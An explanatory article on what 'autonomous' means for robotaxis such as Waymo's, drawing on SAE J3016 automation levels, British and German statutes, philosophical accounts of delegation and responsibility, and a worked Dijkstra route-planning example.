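# Autonomy in self-driving vehicles whose destination a person chooses

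## Who decides what on a self-driving trip

A self-driving vehicle can travel in traffic without a person steering, braking or watching the road. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system. The most familiar examples are robotaxis, which are driverless cars in a managed fleet that carry paying passengers. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs one such fleet in the United States.

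A robotaxi handles traffic without help, but it goes where its passenger asks. How autonomous it is depends on which of its decisions you consider and whose instructions it follows.

### One ride, decision by decision

Suppose a woman in San Francisco wants to visit a friend across town. Her trip involves eight decisions: whether to travel, where to go, where to get in, which route to take, which lane to use, how fast to drive, when to brake, and exactly where to stop.

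The rider alone decides to travel and chooses the destination. In San Francisco she enters it in Waymo's app; in Austin or Atlanta she would book through Uber.

The rider and Waymo both help decide the pick-up point. The app proposes a spot, and the rider can choose an alternative or move the marker on the map, although Waymo warns that she may still have to walk to the car. A setting in Waymo's *Accessibility features* brings the car to her side of the street, but Waymo warns that even this may leave her a few minutes' walk. Under Waymo's rules, the car waits up to five minutes, unless it has to move to avoid blocking a busy road.

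Waymo chooses the route. In its account of feedback from riders in Phoenix, Waymo (2021) referred to "the route we take" between pick-up and drop-off, and listed routing among the things riders commonly asked about. The passenger can still change the route by adding stops or by moving the drop-off point during the ride, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*. Waymo's *At a glance* explains that if she gets out at an intermediate stop, the car drives off and may serve other people until she presses a button to call it back.

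The automated driving system chooses the lane and speed and decides when to brake, without passenger input. Waymo's engineers influence these choices because they set the driving style before the passenger booked. They designed the system to be "cautious and defensive", and Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* tell riders to expect more sudden braking than they are used to from human drivers.

At the end of the trip, the system looks for a place where the car can pull in near the door the passenger asked for. Waymo promises no more than that, because "many things can keep the car from pulling up to your exact spot".

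### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided the decisions involved in driving into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, including whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking or changing lanes. Operational decisions are the driver's small, moment-to-moment corrections of steering and braking. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces the idea to Michon's inaugural lecture of 1971 and also describes a very similar scheme that Donges published in 1982, with the levels of navigation, guidance and stabilisation.

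Michon had human drivers in mind, and clinicians still apply his levels to them. *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools for assessing fitness to drive*, a protocol for examining people after a brain injury, assigns a time scale of milliseconds to the operational level, seconds to the tactical and minutes or even hours to the strategic. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, also about brain injury, lists the goals of the trip, the choice of transport and the weighing of costs and risks among the strategic decisions, most of which drivers make before they start driving.

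On the San Francisco ride, the decision to travel, the destination, the pick-up point and the route are strategic. Lane choice is tactical, and braking for a cyclist who swerves is operational. The other two of the eight decisions are harder to classify. The drop-off address is part of the trip plan, but finding a free stretch of kerb near it is a manoeuvre. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies* treats speed as tactical, while *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) includes a driver's general choice of speed in the strategic plan, along with the route.

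The software in self-driving cars follows much the same order. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* describes a route planner that passes its plan to a behaviour planner, which sets the manoeuvres. A trajectory planner turns each manoeuvre into an exact path, and a controller moves the vehicle along it. Each component receives its goal from the one above, except the route planner, which is at the top and so must receive its goal from outside the software.

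The destination usually comes from a principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf the vehicle acts and whose instructions it follows. The term comes from the law of agency. A vehicle can have several principals. The passenger is one during her ride, and Waymo is another, since it runs the service and can send the car to someone else once she gets out. A parent may be a third. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that riders aged 13 to 17 need an account linked to that of a parent or guardian.

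A commercial interest in a car does not by itself make a company the car's principal. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft earns money from Waymo rides booked in its app and collects a fee for each available car that it maintains, charges and cleans, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. Servicing the cars gives Lyft no say over where they go, so Lyft is a principal only so far as the cars follow its instructions.

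### The driving task, and what it leaves out

Engineers have written Michon's division into their standard vocabulary. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the industry cites as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, prepared it jointly with ISO, the international standards body.

A standards shop lists the April 2021 edition as SAE International's current version, and *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) still builds on it. It will probably be replaced at some point, because by October 2025 ISO had marked its own version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

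The central term is the dynamic driving task. SAE International defines it as all the real-time operational and tactical functions that operating a vehicle in road traffic requires. It names six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and slowing down
- monitoring the surroundings
- responding to objects and events
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

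The definition excludes strategic functions "such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". A waypoint is a place on the way, like the flower shop.

SAE International leaves these out on the grounds that users determine the strategic side of driving, even when software does part of the work, such as planning the route. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that a user controls strategic tasks either directly or by setting the objectives that an automated planner then pursues. The exclusion is a convention and does not rest on any finding about what software can do. SAE International itself accepts that a fleet's software may select destinations for purposes that a dispatcher has set.

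"User" is also a broad term, covering drivers, passengers, people who stand ready to take over, dispatchers who put driverless vehicles into service, and remote assistants. A decision can therefore be "user-determined" even if the passenger had no part in it. SAE International lists authorising each trip, including payment and route selection, as part of running a fleet. Its examples of driverless vehicles differ in how the route is chosen. A shuttle on a corporate campus follows a route that the dispatcher specifies. A delivery vehicle in a business district keeps to roads that the dispatcher specifies, though not necessarily to set routes. A third vehicle needs only a destination from its user and finds its own route.

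Remote assistants have a narrower job. They might, for example, look through a stopped car's cameras and tell the system that the object ahead is an empty bag, or supply a path around roadworks. SAE International also counts giving the system revised goals as remote assistance, but it classes choosing destinations or departure times as dispatching, even if the same employee does both jobs in one shift.

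### Levels 0 to 5, and a car sent to the airport

J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, which divide between a person and a system the dynamic driving task and the response when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most gives warnings or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Not applicable |
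| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | Does the rest and supervises | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds and supervises | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task | Stays ready to take over on request | Limited conditions |
| 4, high driving automation | Performs the whole task and handles failures itself | Nothing, while the system is engaged | Limited conditions |
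| 5, full driving automation | The same as at Level 4 | Nothing, while the system is engaged | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

At Levels 4 and 5, handling a failure means bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop when the trip cannot or should not continue. Each level applies to a feature, not a whole car, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control on the motorway and Level 4 parking at the end of the trip. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do.

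No row of the table includes the choice of destination. SAE International states in a note to its own version that the driving task does not include determining destinations or deciding when to travel. A vehicle can therefore be at any level, including Level 5, without choosing where it goes.

In one of the standard's examples, the owner of a Level 5 car sends it out empty to an airport to pick up several family members and bring them home. The relatives are passengers for the whole return trip, and the system handles every junction and lane change in both directions. The car has fewer restrictions on where and when it can drive than any robotaxi in service, but the owner still decided that the trip should happen, which airport to go to, whom to collect and where to take them. Elsewhere, SAE International describes a Level 5 system as one that can complete whole trips "once programmed with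 a destination". It avoids the word "autonomous" partly because such systems operate on their users' commands.

The example includes no rule for whether relatives who want to eat on the way home may redirect the car or must call the owner first. The levels cannot settle this because they specify who or what does the driving, without ranking the people who give orders.

### The operational design domain

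A Level 4 driving system differs from a Level 5 system in having an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work. These conditions can include the area, road type, speed, weather, time of day and details such as visible lane markings. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a Level 4 vehicle is about to leave its domain and nobody takes over, the system brings it to a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system has no such domain, but it may still pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road, where a human driver could not continue either.

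A small domain makes the driving easier, which is why airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. It also leaves less to decide about the trip. In another example, a driverless truck collects parts at a seaport and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its domain is the port and the specific roads from there to the centre, so whoever defined the domain also chose the route and the destination.

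A robotaxi passenger can choose any destination within the service area, whose boundary the company sets. In October 2026, Waymo expanded its service by nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The expansion allowed passengers in Nashville to ride to the zoo, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. The boundary of a service area does not necessarily mark the limit of the technology. SAE International notes that companies may also restrict a domain to protect revenue or manage risk.

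### How far robotaxis had spread by late 2026

In early September 2026, Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By late October, the company said it served 15 metropolitan areas and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, UA.News reported. It had provided about 50,000 a week in May 2024. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, across Los Angeles, San Francisco, Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, and that they add about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which also reports plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

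These numbers come from the operator, but California's regulator also has data for that state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports California Public Utilities Commission data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. Compared with the company's total, that would mean up to seven in ten of its rides were in California, so the figure of 15 metropolitan areas may make the rides seem more evenly spread than they are.

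UA.News names Tesla, Zoox and Motional as Waymo competitors that are also expanding in the American market. Lyft earns money from every available car in Nashville, but its finance chief, Michael Brous, told Sriram in November that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. He blamed hardware, regulation, operational difficulties and a wider backlash against AI.

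## What "autonomous" means, and autonomous from whom

SAE International keeps the word "autonomous" out of J3016, although most people who write about robotaxis use it freely. The disagreement is about whether a machine that takes its destination from a passenger can be autonomous at all, and the two sides often mean different things by the word.

### Three senses of the word

In the least demanding sense, a machine is autonomous if nobody directly controls it, either by hand or from a distance. Brad Templeton, a consultant in the field, reports in *Self-driving cars, autonomous vehicles, driverless cars and robocars* that roboticists have for many years used "autonomous" to mean "not remote controlled". A Waymo car crossing San Francisco is autonomous in this sense because nobody steers it, although a remote assistant may tell it that the object ahead is an empty bag.

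Journalists use the word in much the same way. The Associated Press advises reporters not to call a car with features such as lane-keeping assistance "semi-autonomous", because a human driver must still be ready to take over. Waymo welcomed the advice and had a commercial reason to, since it distinguishes Waymo's cars from those that only help a driver.

A car can be fully autonomous in this sense and still need someone to tell it where to go. The definition in TechTarget's *self-driving car (autonomous car or driverless car)* requires a fully autonomous vehicle to reach "a predetermined destination" without human intervention. One of Templeton's readers likewise described an autonomous car in 2013 as one where you get in and say "drive to the store", and the car works out the route, drives there and parks.

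Self-sufficiency is a stricter standard. In the Gardner Business Media interview *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, Barbara Wendling, a Mercedes-Benz engineer who chaired the task force behind J3016, said that in robotics an autonomous system is one that uses no external sources of information. She and Templeton therefore disagree about what roboticists mean by "autonomous".

Taken literally, Wendling's standard would exclude every robotaxi, because the booking reaches the car over a phone network. The engineer David Fernández Llorca proposes a looser standard in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*. He argues that a car is equally autonomous whether it learns that a traffic light is red from its own camera or from a radio signal. But he thinks self-sufficiency suggests a car with no limits on where it can drive, so he reserves "autonomous" for Level 5, which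 excludes a robotaxi that works only inside a service area.

The third sense is self-government. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to cities that lived under their own laws. In Wendling's legal version, an autonomous system defines its own rules of operation. She does not want that from cars, which ought to obey the rules of the road. A car that governed itself completely would be a self-directed vehicle, which no robotaxi is. It would set its own ends as well as its own rules, and would not hold those ends on behalf of any principal.

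### Why SAE International calls the word a misnomer

J3016 has a section on deprecated terms, which lists "autonomous" alongside "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". SAE International gives two main reasons for rejecting "autonomous".

The meaning of "autonomous" has drifted. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Others later stretched it to cover everything an automated system does. Some people now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it at every level, and some American states define it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. SAE International says this loose usage obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outside parties. It would call a vehicle that depends on such communication "cooperative".

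The other reason is that autonomy, in legal theory, means the capacity to govern oneself. SAE International argues that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity, because they run on algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users". Nichols, explaining the standard to SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), said that the word suggests a device with "its own direction on what it wants to do" and that nobody is building one.

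Obeying commands and running on algorithms are separate grounds for denying that a car is autonomous, and the first is stronger. A system that obeys a command has no authority over whatever the command settles. But a passenger who names a destination commands nothing else, so her choice does not show that the car lacks authority over lanes or braking. The argument from algorithms is weaker because it does not depend on who picks the destination. It would apply equally to a car that ignored its passengers and chose every destination by calculation.

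Templeton associates the case for saying "automated" instead of "autonomous" with Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley. Templeton reports that roboticists reply by distinguishing two common meanings of "autonomous". Shladover objects only to the meaning of self-government, they say, and the cars are autonomous in the other sense, independence from direct control. Roboticists also dislike "automated" because to them it describes a dishwasher, or a factory robot that picks up parts and puts them down. Templeton relies on his own acquaintance with the field and cites no survey.

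Fernández Llorca adds that dictionaries define "automatic" as "self-acting", so "automated" has some of the same problem. In J3016, SAE International also advises against the term "automated vehicle", because its levels apply to features and it treats driving, rather than the vehicle, as what engineers automate.

### The car that goes to the beach

Far more people have heard the argument about self-government through a joke than through J3016. In the joke, someone tells a truly autonomous car to drive to work, and it goes to the beach.

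WonderHowTo's *Driverless, Autonomous, Self-Driving… Naming a Baby Is Easier Than Naming New Car* traces the joke to Google's self-driving car team. People were telling it in July 2012, when the Transportation Research Board held its first conference on road vehicle automation. Shladover argued at the conference that no vehicle could be autonomous, since the word implies self-government. Later that day, Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer then at Stanford, told the audience with a smile that it was too late to change the term. Nevada and California were already working on rules for testing "autonomous" vehicles.

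The evidence for the Google origin is weak. WonderHowTo doesn't name anyone who told the joke. Fernández Llorca dates the joke to about 2012, calls its origin "somewhat uncertain", and cites the WonderHowTo article, which he dates to 2017. His account may therefore come from that article, which would have been written about five years after the joke.

Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has since used the joke about the beach trip to illustrate why SAE prefers "automated", and added that a fully autonomous car would be "self-aware". Neither the beach nor self-awareness appears in the passage on "autonomous" in SAE's J3016.

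The joke wrongly treats self-government as disobedience. A person who governs her own life can agree to drive a friend to work and then do it. A car can also fail to follow instructions without governing itself or choosing to go somewhere else, as a reporter found in San Francisco in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He was riding in Peaches, a robotaxi run by Cruise, when the screen showed that the car was moving away from his destination. He called Cruise, whose representative said that the company had redirected the car. It turned back towards his destination, then away again, and Cruise apologised for a malfunction.

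Fernández Llorca answers the joke differently. He argues that autonomy, like automation levels, concerns only tactical and operational decisions, and that strategic decisions will always belong to the user. He concludes that an autonomous vehicle told to drive to the office will "never decide to take us to the beach".

His distinction explains what engineers usually mean, but "never" claims too much, because a convention about which decisions count as driving cannot guarantee how a machine will behave. The word "user" is also a problem, since in J3016 it includes a fleet's dispatcher. If a dispatcher sent the car to the beach with a commuter inside, the car would be obeying a user even though the commuter wanted to go to work.

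### What British and German law count as autonomous

Lawmakers kept the word "autonomous", as Smith predicted. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment, and no individual, controls its motion, and if no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

The definition does not mention destination or route, so a vehicle can travel autonomously even if a person chooses both, as long as nobody controls its motion or monitors it, ready to intervene. The official text, current to 12 June 2026, still marks the section as not in force.

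SAE International discourages the word "control" because it has many legal and technical meanings, and asks anyone who must use it to say what they mean by it. Parliament did roughly that when it limited control to motion. Its definition therefore excludes telling a car where to go, although that is also a kind of control.

The British definition also allows for a person at the wheel. UK Parliament calls someone a "user-in-charge" if she is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. The vehicle can travel autonomously while she reads a book, but not while she watches the road so that she can grab the wheel, even though its equipment does the same work in both cases.

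German law reaches a similar result in a different way. *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?* (Kirchmair, 2021) quotes the road traffic act, which describes a vehicle with an autonomous driving function as one that can perform the driving task independently, without a person driving. The government's bill, in the papers of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament), required approval for both the vehicle and the area where it operates. The quoted definition does not specify who chooses the destination. Someone must still choose one within the approved area, which limits the choice much as a robotaxi's service area does.

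In the German act, "automated" describes a less capable system than "autonomous" does. In Haufe's edition of *§§ 1–6g*, a driver using a "highly or fully automated" system must take over when the system prompts them to, while "autonomous" applies where the law requires no driver. Roboticists would recognise this ranking, but SAE International rejects it.

A vehicle can be independent of a driver but still subject to intervention by someone else. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) describes a minimal-risk state that the vehicle can enter on its own or when prompted by the technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating.

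In a statement for a 2021 Bundestag hearing, an expert with experience of vehicle approval called the word "autonomous" unsuitable and even misleading, because it had meant something else for centuries. The expert translated it as *selbstständig* and *unabhängig*, roughly "self-reliant" and "independent". The statutory definition also uses *selbstständig*, in a variant spelling. The expert and the lawmakers disagreed about how much the independence has to cover, and the lawmakers had limited it to the driving task.

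Everyday German uses "autonomous" more loosely than the statute does. The research service of the Bundestag (2026) wrote that Level 4 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "autonomous driving", and gave the robotaxi as its example of Level 5. Under J3016, however, a robotaxi confined to a city is at Level 4. In 2025 the British government told Parliament that it intended to restrict the terms used in advertising. Companies would be able to market a vehicle under protected terms, possibly including "self-driving", only if it was authorised.

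### Autonomous from someone, about something, within limits

Both statutes specify a person the vehicle operates without, a task it performs, and a place or set of conditions. A philosophical account of autonomy has the same structure. On this relational account, "the car is autonomous" is incomplete, like "the house is nearer", without specifying from whom the car is autonomous, about which decision, and within what limits.

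The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed such an account for software agents. *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003) treats autonomy as a relation, in which one agent is autonomous from another with respect to some action or goal. Their earlier *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998) shows how this relation arises when one agent, the client, gives another a task. Delegation is closed when the client specifies the whole plan for the agent to carry out, and open when the client names the goal and leaves the agent to find a plan. Open delegation gives the agent discretion, meaning the choices that the instruction leaves to it.

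A passenger who enters an address sets the result and leaves the route planner to work out how to achieve it, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call open delegation. They also distinguish autonomy about means from autonomy about goals, so an agent may have a great deal of the first and none of the second.

The philosopher Vincent Müller also distinguishes two notions of autonomy in his encyclopaedia entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020). Philosophers often use a strong notion, which underlies responsibility and personhood. Robotics uses a weaker, technical notion, in which a system is autonomous from human control to some degree. In his view, responsibility requires autonomy, but a system can have some technical autonomy without being responsible for anything.

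The definitions in dispute look less contradictory once the missing terms are filled in.

| Who uses the word | Autonomous from whom | About what | Within what limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | An individual who controls the vehicle or monitors it ready to intervene | The vehicle's motion | The locations and circumstances of the intended travel |
| The German act, as Kirchmair quotes it | A person driving | The driving task | An approved operating area |
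| TechTarget | A human operator | Getting to a destination already chosen | Roads that nobody has adapted for the vehicle |
| Whoever told the beach joke | The passenger | The destination | None |

In the joke, "autonomous" refers to choosing the destination. Someone who laughs at it and then calls a robotaxi autonomous has not contradicted herself, because in the second case she means that the car drives itself.

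For an ordinary ride, the relational account supports a short argument:

1. To call a system autonomous from someone about a decision is to say that the system makes the decision and the other party does not.
2. The passenger decides on the destination.
3. The vehicle decides on the route, and the passenger does not.
4. Therefore the vehicle is autonomous from the passenger about the route, but not about the destination.

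The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The second premise is true of most rides, though a parent may have chosen the destination for a child. The third is less secure, because a passenger can influence the route by adding a stop, and Waymo's staff wrote the software that picks the route. Whether the car or the company gets credit for the route makes little difference to the passenger, since someone else picks it in both cases, but it matters a good deal to whether the car is autonomous from Waymo.

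The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is a proposal about what "autonomous" means and can't be proved by inspecting a car. Its main advantage is that it explains how Shladover and the roboticists could agree about what the same vehicles did and still disagree about the word. Its drawback is that anyone who calls a vehicle autonomous must also say from whom.

### "Go by Elm Street"

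Suppose the woman visiting her friend has entered the address, and the route planner finds twelve sensible routes across town. It may pick any of them. She then tells the car to take Elm Street because she wants to see the lights there. Three of the twelve routes use Elm Street, so the planner can now choose only among those three. If she dictated every turn, the planner would have only one possible route.

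The car has the same cameras, maps and software as a minute earlier, and it could still plan all twelve routes. But it has less autonomy from her about this trip, because she has made part of a decision she had previously left open. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, she has made the delegation more closed. Counting routes is a crude measure, and more careful numerical scales exist, but it is enough to show that the change came from the instruction.

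Autonomy can mean an ability, which an instruction cannot remove. In this sense, a car following an instruction is as autonomous as ever and simply has less opportunity to use that ability. J3016's levels are built around this sense, so a Level 4 feature remains at Level 4 even on a test car with a supervisor ready to intervene. Under the British definition, however, that test car would not be travelling autonomously, because an individual is monitoring it.

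People need both ideas. An engineer choosing a route planner wants to know what it can do. A passenger who wants to know why the car avoided the motorway needs to know who chose the route, and she can't work that out from what the planner can do.

### Thermostats, taxi drivers and manufacturers

The relational account requires so little for autonomy that even a thermostat has it. A thermostat turns the heating on at three in the morning without anyone approving it, so it is autonomous from the householder about when the boiler runs. Many people will see this as a good reason to reject the account.

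The best reply is to accept that the thermostat has some autonomy, but very little. The householder chose the temperature, and the thermostat can only switch the boiler on or off according to one measurement. A route planner compares many possible routes as traffic changes, and the rest of the driving system responds to individual cyclists its engineers knew nothing about. The account can describe these differences by listing the decisions each system makes and the limits on them. It can also exclude some machines. Nichols gave windscreen wipers as an example of a simple automated device, because they keep going after a person turns a switch. The person decides when ordinary wipers start and stop, so the wipers have no autonomy over that, though wipers that respond to a rain sensor have a little.

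Roboticists want "autonomous" to describe only machines more advanced than a dishwasher, and the relational account does not make that distinction. Anyone who wants it must add a threshold, such as a minimum number of alternatives the system compares or a minimum range of conditions it can handle, and justify where that threshold is set.

Taxi drivers take destinations from strangers all day, and nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. If following a passenger's choice of destination makes a robotaxi less autonomous, it should also make a human driver less autonomous.

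During the ride, a taxi driver has no more autonomy from the passenger over the destination than a robotaxi does, but both usually have discretion over the route. A passenger who says "go by Elm Street" takes some of that discretion away from either. The comparison therefore supports the account. It also explains what is wrong with the beach joke, since driving people to work on request is a self-governing taxi driver's job.

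The two drivers differ in what they can decide apart from the passenger's instruction. The human driver chose the job and may quit, and he can go to the beach when his shift ends. He also has preferences about which fares to accept. One of Templeton's readers complained of New York taxi drivers who announced that they did not go to Queens. A robotaxi also stays out of certain districts, but the company sets that boundary. So the human driver has autonomy from his passengers and his employer in a large part of his life, and a robotaxi has nothing comparable. This comparison does not settle whether a machine's goals could ever be its own.

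A vehicle's autonomy from its manufacturer is the hardest to establish. The manufacturer's engineers decided how much weight to give a shorter journey over a smoother one, and how much room the vehicle should leave a cyclist. The passenger chooses the destination and the manufacturer sets every other objective, so the vehicle seems to have no decisions left to make.

That conclusion confuses setting an objective with making the choices that serve it. An engineer may have given the planner a rule that favours the quickest route. But if the car turns left one morning because a fire engine is blocking the next junction, nobody at the company made that decision. The car made it by applying the engineer's rule to facts that only the car had. The vehicle is therefore autonomous from its manufacturer in choosing the turn, but not in favouring the quickest route.

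It stretches the word "decide" a long way to say that the engineer decided the turn in advance, without knowing it, because her rule and the facts together fixed it. A parliament that sets a pension formula has not decided what each pensioner will receive in the way that a clerk decides a disputed claim. But some rules settle a particular result more directly than others. If an engineer hard-codes a ban on left turns at one junction, she has made that decision herself, and the car only carries it out.

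SAE International makes nearly the same division when it quotes Smith's advice on the word "control". Smith wrote that anyone using the word should describe the goals, inputs, processes and outputs to the extent that a human designer determines them, and the authority of human or computer agents to the extent that the designer does not. The manufacturer's objection concerns what the designer determines, while whatever autonomy the car has from its manufacturer lies in its authority over what the designer leaves undetermined.

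### Supervised agency and responsibility

If a car makes decisions that nobody else made, it may seem that nobody is responsible when one of those decisions kills a person. Philosophers call this worry a responsibility gap. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm addressed it by asking what kind of agent a self-driving car is before asking whom to blame.

Nyholm accepts that such a car is an agent in a limited sense. It pursues goals within a particular domain, using representations of its surroundings, and follows rules such as traffic laws. But its agency is supervised and deferential, because some person or organisation has authority over it and can stop it or take control. He contrasts this with responsible agency, which cars lack because they cannot understand criticism of what they did and either defend their conduct or change it in response.

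Nyholm describes driving with automation as a collaboration in which humans have the leading role. To find the responsible party, he would ask who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, and who understands at least in broad terms how it works. The answers can differ between vehicles, as in two 2016 crashes that Nyholm discussed. In one, a Tesla owner died while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that he was supposed to supervise. In the other, a Google test car hit a bus. Google and its engineers had much of the supervisory role in that case, and the company accepted some of the responsibility and adjusted its software.

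For a robotaxi ride, the answer to most of Nyholm's questions is the company. The passenger chose the destination and can ask to stop, but she does not supervise the driving and has no say in how cautious it is. It would be strange to blame her for the car's bad lane change just because she chose to visit a friend. She might deserve blame for the destination itself, for example if she used the car to flee a robbery she had committed.

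British law makes a similar division. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to meet the self-driving test. On journeys without a user-in-charge, regulations may require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. None of these duties requires the car to be a responsible agent.

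Roos de Jong answered Nyholm in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2020). She pointed out that people cannot always fully predict or control the decisions of automated systems, and that machines cannot respond to blame and punishment as humans do. She doubted that treating the car as one partner in a collaboration solves the problem. The retribution gap in her title, which the philosopher John Danaher described in 2016, is the gap between people's wish to see a wrongdoer punished and the absence of anyone who deserves punishment.

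The objection is strongest where supervision is real but remote. An engineer who helped write a route planner may have supervised it as well as anyone could and still have had no way to foresee one fatal turn. Answering Nyholm's questions can show that her company ought to investigate, pay compensation and fix the software, but not that she or anyone else there did something that deserves punishment. A legislature can assign the first kind of responsibility by statute, as the British one has, but whether someone deserves punishment depends on what that person knew and could have done.

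## How a vehicle finds the fastest route to a given destination

When the woman in San Francisco enters her friend's address, the car's route planner must choose among many routes across town. Computer scientists call this the shortest-path problem, although "shortest" usually means quickest. They turn the road map into a graph, in which each junction is a vertex and each stretch of road between neighboring junctions is an edge. A two-way street counts as two edges, one in each direction. Every edge e has a non-negative weight c(e), which in the simplest case is the driving time in minutes.

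Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, state the problem in nearly these terms. Given the car's position s and a destination g, find the path from s to g, made of edges e₁, e₂, …, eₖ, that has the lowest total

c(e₁) + c(e₂) + … + c(eₖ).

The passenger supplies the destination, g. The developer or operator supplies the cost function, which is the rule for turning facts about a road into a number. Traffic data supply the current values, such as how slowly cars are moving on a particular bridge. The planner works out only the path. It can return a path that ends at g or report that none exists, but no step of the calculation could replace g with another place.

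### A network small enough to solve by hand

In this example, one-way roads join four junctions, A, B, C and D. Driving from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5 and C to D takes 8. The passenger is at A and wants to go to D.

The standard method is an algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. It records the quickest time found so far to each junction, and repeatedly picks the unprocessed junction with the lowest time.

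1. Start at A, at 0 minutes. The roads out of A lead to B in 4 minutes and to C in 2.
2. C has the lowest time, so its 2 minutes are final. Going on from C, the car reaches B in 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, which replaces the 4, and D in 2 + 8 = 10.
3. B now has the lowest time, so its 3 minutes are final. From B the car reaches D in 3 + 5 = 8 minutes, which replaces the 10.
4. Only D remains, at 8 minutes. The best path is A-C-B-D.

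The algorithm can treat C's time as final in step 2 because any other route to C would have to start with the road to B, which already takes 4 minutes, and no later road can reduce the total. This guarantee requires that no road have a negative travel time. It would fail if a developer favored a scenic road by subtracting so much from its travel time that the result fell below zero.

Suppose a jam raises the time from C to B to 6 minutes. The fastest way to B is then the direct road, which takes 4 minutes, and the best path becomes A-B-D, at 9 minutes. Now suppose the jam remains, but the road from B to D is a motorway and the passenger dislikes motorways, so the planner adds a 3-minute penalty to it. The best path is then A-C-D, at 10 minutes.

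| Situation | Cost of A-B-D | Cost of A-C-B-D | Cost of A-C-D | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 9 | 8 | 10 | A-C-B-D |
| Jam from C to B | 9 | 13 | 10 | A-B-D |
| Jam, and a penalty on the motorway | 12 | 16 | 10 | A-C-D |

The best path is different in every row, and every path ends at D.

The penalty enters the sum in the same way as the jam, but it reflects the passenger's preference rather than a condition of the road. A-B-D still takes 9 minutes to drive, even though the bottom row shows 12. Avoiding the motorway makes the passenger's trip one minute longer. Any penalty above one minute would have had the same effect here, and any smaller one would have left her on the motorway.

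### Making the search fast on a real map

Researchers test the speed of route-finding algorithms on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way edges. Bast and colleagues ran Dijkstra's algorithm on this map between randomly chosen pairs of points. The average search took 2.2 seconds on a server of the period and examined more than nine million junctions, because the search spreads from the starting point in every direction, including away from the destination.

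The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") adds the time taken to reach each junction to an estimate of the time still to go, and examines the junction with the lowest sum first. In the jammed network, before the penalty, the quickest way to D takes 5 minutes from B and 8 from C. With perfect estimates, B would score 4 + 5 = 9 and C would score 2 + 8 = 10. The search would go from A to B to D without examining C, which Dijkstra's algorithm examines before B.

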